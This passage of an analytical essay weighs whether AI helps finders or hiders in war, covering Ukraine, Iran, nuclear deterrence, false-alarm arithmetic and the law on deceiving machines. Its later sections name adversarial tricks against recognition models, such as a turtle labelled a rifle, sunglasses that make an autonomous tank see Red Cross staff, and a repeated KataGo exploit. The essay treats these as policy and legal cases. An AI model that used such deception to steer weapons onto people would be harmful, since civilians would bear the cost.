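The war in Ukraine supports the view that massed forces are hard to hide. Drones detect build-ups far behind the front, and they still spotted soldiers under heat-blocking blankets about a third of the time. But this has not brought either side a quick victory. Iran better fits Geist and Blumenthal's prediction that uncertainty would persist. Months of bombing and surveillance left Western agencies with inconsistent estimates of its missiles.

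Neither war shows that AI caused the hiders' successes. Tunnels, bulldozers and foam drones work without it, and no public source describes a fog-of-war machine in use. Both wars fit a more modest conclusion, that finders do well against forces that have to move or gather, and hiders do well with equipment that can wait underground or is cheap to copy.

### Would AI expose nuclear forces?

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Countries therefore hide some of their missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Several analysts fear that AI could make even these missiles easy to find, which might tempt a country to try to destroy them in a surprise attack. Geist disagreed in a 2023 book, and *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) reviews the book's argument in detail.

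Geist gives two reasons why more data won't solve the finder's problem. First, some of the data are wrong, and the finder needs a theory to decide which, and that theory can't come from the same data. Second, many different arrangements of enemy forces could explain the same reports, and the computation needed to sort through them can grow much faster than the number of reports.

The time needed to check every combination of reports grows quickly with the number of reports. If each report may be true or false, 50 reports allow $2^{50}$ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would take 13 days. With 80 reports, it would take 38 million years. Real systems use more efficient methods, and Lin similarly objects that the theoretical limits apply to the worst case, which a commander may never face, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. But both objections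 rely on assumptions about the problem, and an enemy who guessed those assumptions could try to violate them.

Lin also attaches great importance to Geist's argument that countries won't leave their nuclear forces unchanged while an opponent learns to find them. They know their own launchers better than anyone else and can test decoys and jammers against them in private. When radar exposed bombers, air forces jammed it and flew lower.

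The hider also needs to succeed only rarely. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker can find and destroy each with a probability of 99 per cent. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

A single surviving nuclear launcher could destroy a city, whereas in a conventional war, destroying 99 launchers out of 100 would be a triumph. But the chance that at least one nuclear launcher survives depends on whether they are hidden independently. If they all rely on the same disguise and the attacker sees through it, none may survive.

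If Geist is right, AI may help nuclear deterrence hold. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks that AI has no single effect on deterrence. Deterrence is more likely to fail when countries misread each other, so better predictions of an opponent's intentions could strengthen it if they are reliable. According to a review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* in the journal Insight Turkey, Geist expects countries to seek security by impairing their opponents' view of the situation. This creates a difficulty for his argument, because a country that can't see its opponent's missiles may also be unable to see that no attack is coming.

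### Long wars and false alarms

Adaptation could make wars longer, though the evidence is only suggestive. Countries have less reason to keep fighting when they agree on which of them would win. If deception hides how much military strength each side has left, both may expect to win and continue. Forces that disperse to survive also find it harder to gather for a decisive attack. The fighting with Iran has resumed repeatedly, but politics and the lack of bombs that could reach deep tunnels may explain that just as well as hidden missiles do.

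Overconfidence can start a war as well as prolong one. A leader who believes that software has found nearly all of an enemy's launchers may attack when a better-informed leader would not. An Atlantic Council study imagines a future in which military AI brings little real advantage, but governments believe the hype, rush unfinished weapons into service, and mistake routine exercises for preparations to attack. The study considers a calmer future more likely.

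Attacks are so rare that even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. If there is one attack in ten years, or 3,650 days, a system that detects it and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other days will produce about 37 alarms, of which one is right. If an enemy plants enough false signals to double the number of false alarms, only about one alarm in 73 will be right. The government can put its forces on alert every time, but this exhausts them, and the other side's warning system may classify the alerts as preparation for war. Or it can start to ignore alarms, including the real one. Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world", with more vigilance and more fatigue.

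The Atlantic Council's study found no new kind of vulnerability in military AI and expresses less concern about AI itself, although it sees more room for human error and miscalculation. Its experts thought an adversary would most likely blind sensors, spread confusing information, damage undersea cables or spy on suppliers, all of which are older than machine learning. Workshop participants ranked possible responses to a fictional drone attack on the Baltic region. They mostly preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and considered a nuclear weapon designed to disable electronics the least likely and most escalatory response. The study concludes that damage and casualties determine how far a conflict escalates, whether or not AI was involved.

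This is reassuring about real attacks, but the participants were responding to an attack that had already happened in the scenario. Leaders who receive a false warning have to decide before there is any damage to assess. The claim that AI's vulnerabilities are nothing new is also easier to accept for cables and servers than for a model's blind spots. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary software fault once they find it, but KataGo kept losing to new versions of an attack its developer already knew about.

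### Disguise and the danger to civilians

An army that wants to evade a recognition model has a strong reason to look civilian, since a careful enemy will have trained the model not to flag civilians. As with the striped trucks, the enemy can then catch the disguised vehicles only by flagging more civilian ones.

Suppose drones observe 100 military vehicles and 9,900 civilian ones, and 20 of the military vehicles look like delivery vans. A model flags the other 80 and, by mistake, 10 civilian vehicles. Engineers then broaden its criteria so that it also catches 15 of the disguised vehicles, but it now flags 2 per cent of the civilian ones, or 198. The change adds 15 military vehicles and 188 civilian ones to the list. A commander who attacked everything on the longer list would hit more than 12 additional civilian vehicles for each additional military one.

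The law of armed conflict allows a great deal of deception. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law obliges him to protect someone and then betraying that trust. An inflatable launcher is a lawful decoy, but soldiers who pose as civilians to get close enough to shoot commit perfidy. A military lorry disguised as a bread van just to get past a drone is a harder case, because the disguise hides the lorry but doesn't kill anyone.

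The law also bans misuse of certain signs, including the red cross. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) explains that unlimited deception would make everyone a potential threat. Real ambulances would then be less safe.

It is unclear how these rules apply when the enemy deceives a machine. Kwik imagines soldiers whose patterned sunglasses cause an autonomous tank to classify them as Red Cross staff. They walk up to the tank and destroy it. No person trusted them, so lawyers could disagree about whether this is perfidy. The soldiers might also know that the tank didn't shoot without knowing which label it gave them.

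An adversary could also turn a model against civilians. Researchers at MIT made a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier consistently labelled as a rifle. In another of Kwik's fictional examples, an army hands out such turtles in an occupied town so that the occupier's automated guns will shoot the people carrying them. Kwik argues that handing them out would itself be an unlawful attack, because the army intends the deaths. For less obvious cases, Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* proposes a test based on whether the harm was foreseeable.

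Corn, a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command, is more hesitant to hold the deceiver responsible. On D-Day, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. The ruse could have endangered the people living there. Under the Oslo Manual, a guide to the law on new weapons, someone who takes control of an enemy's weapon becomes responsible for what it does. Corn doubts that feeding an enemy false data amounts to control. If it did, the army that fired on the wrong place could argue that it no longer had a duty to check the target.
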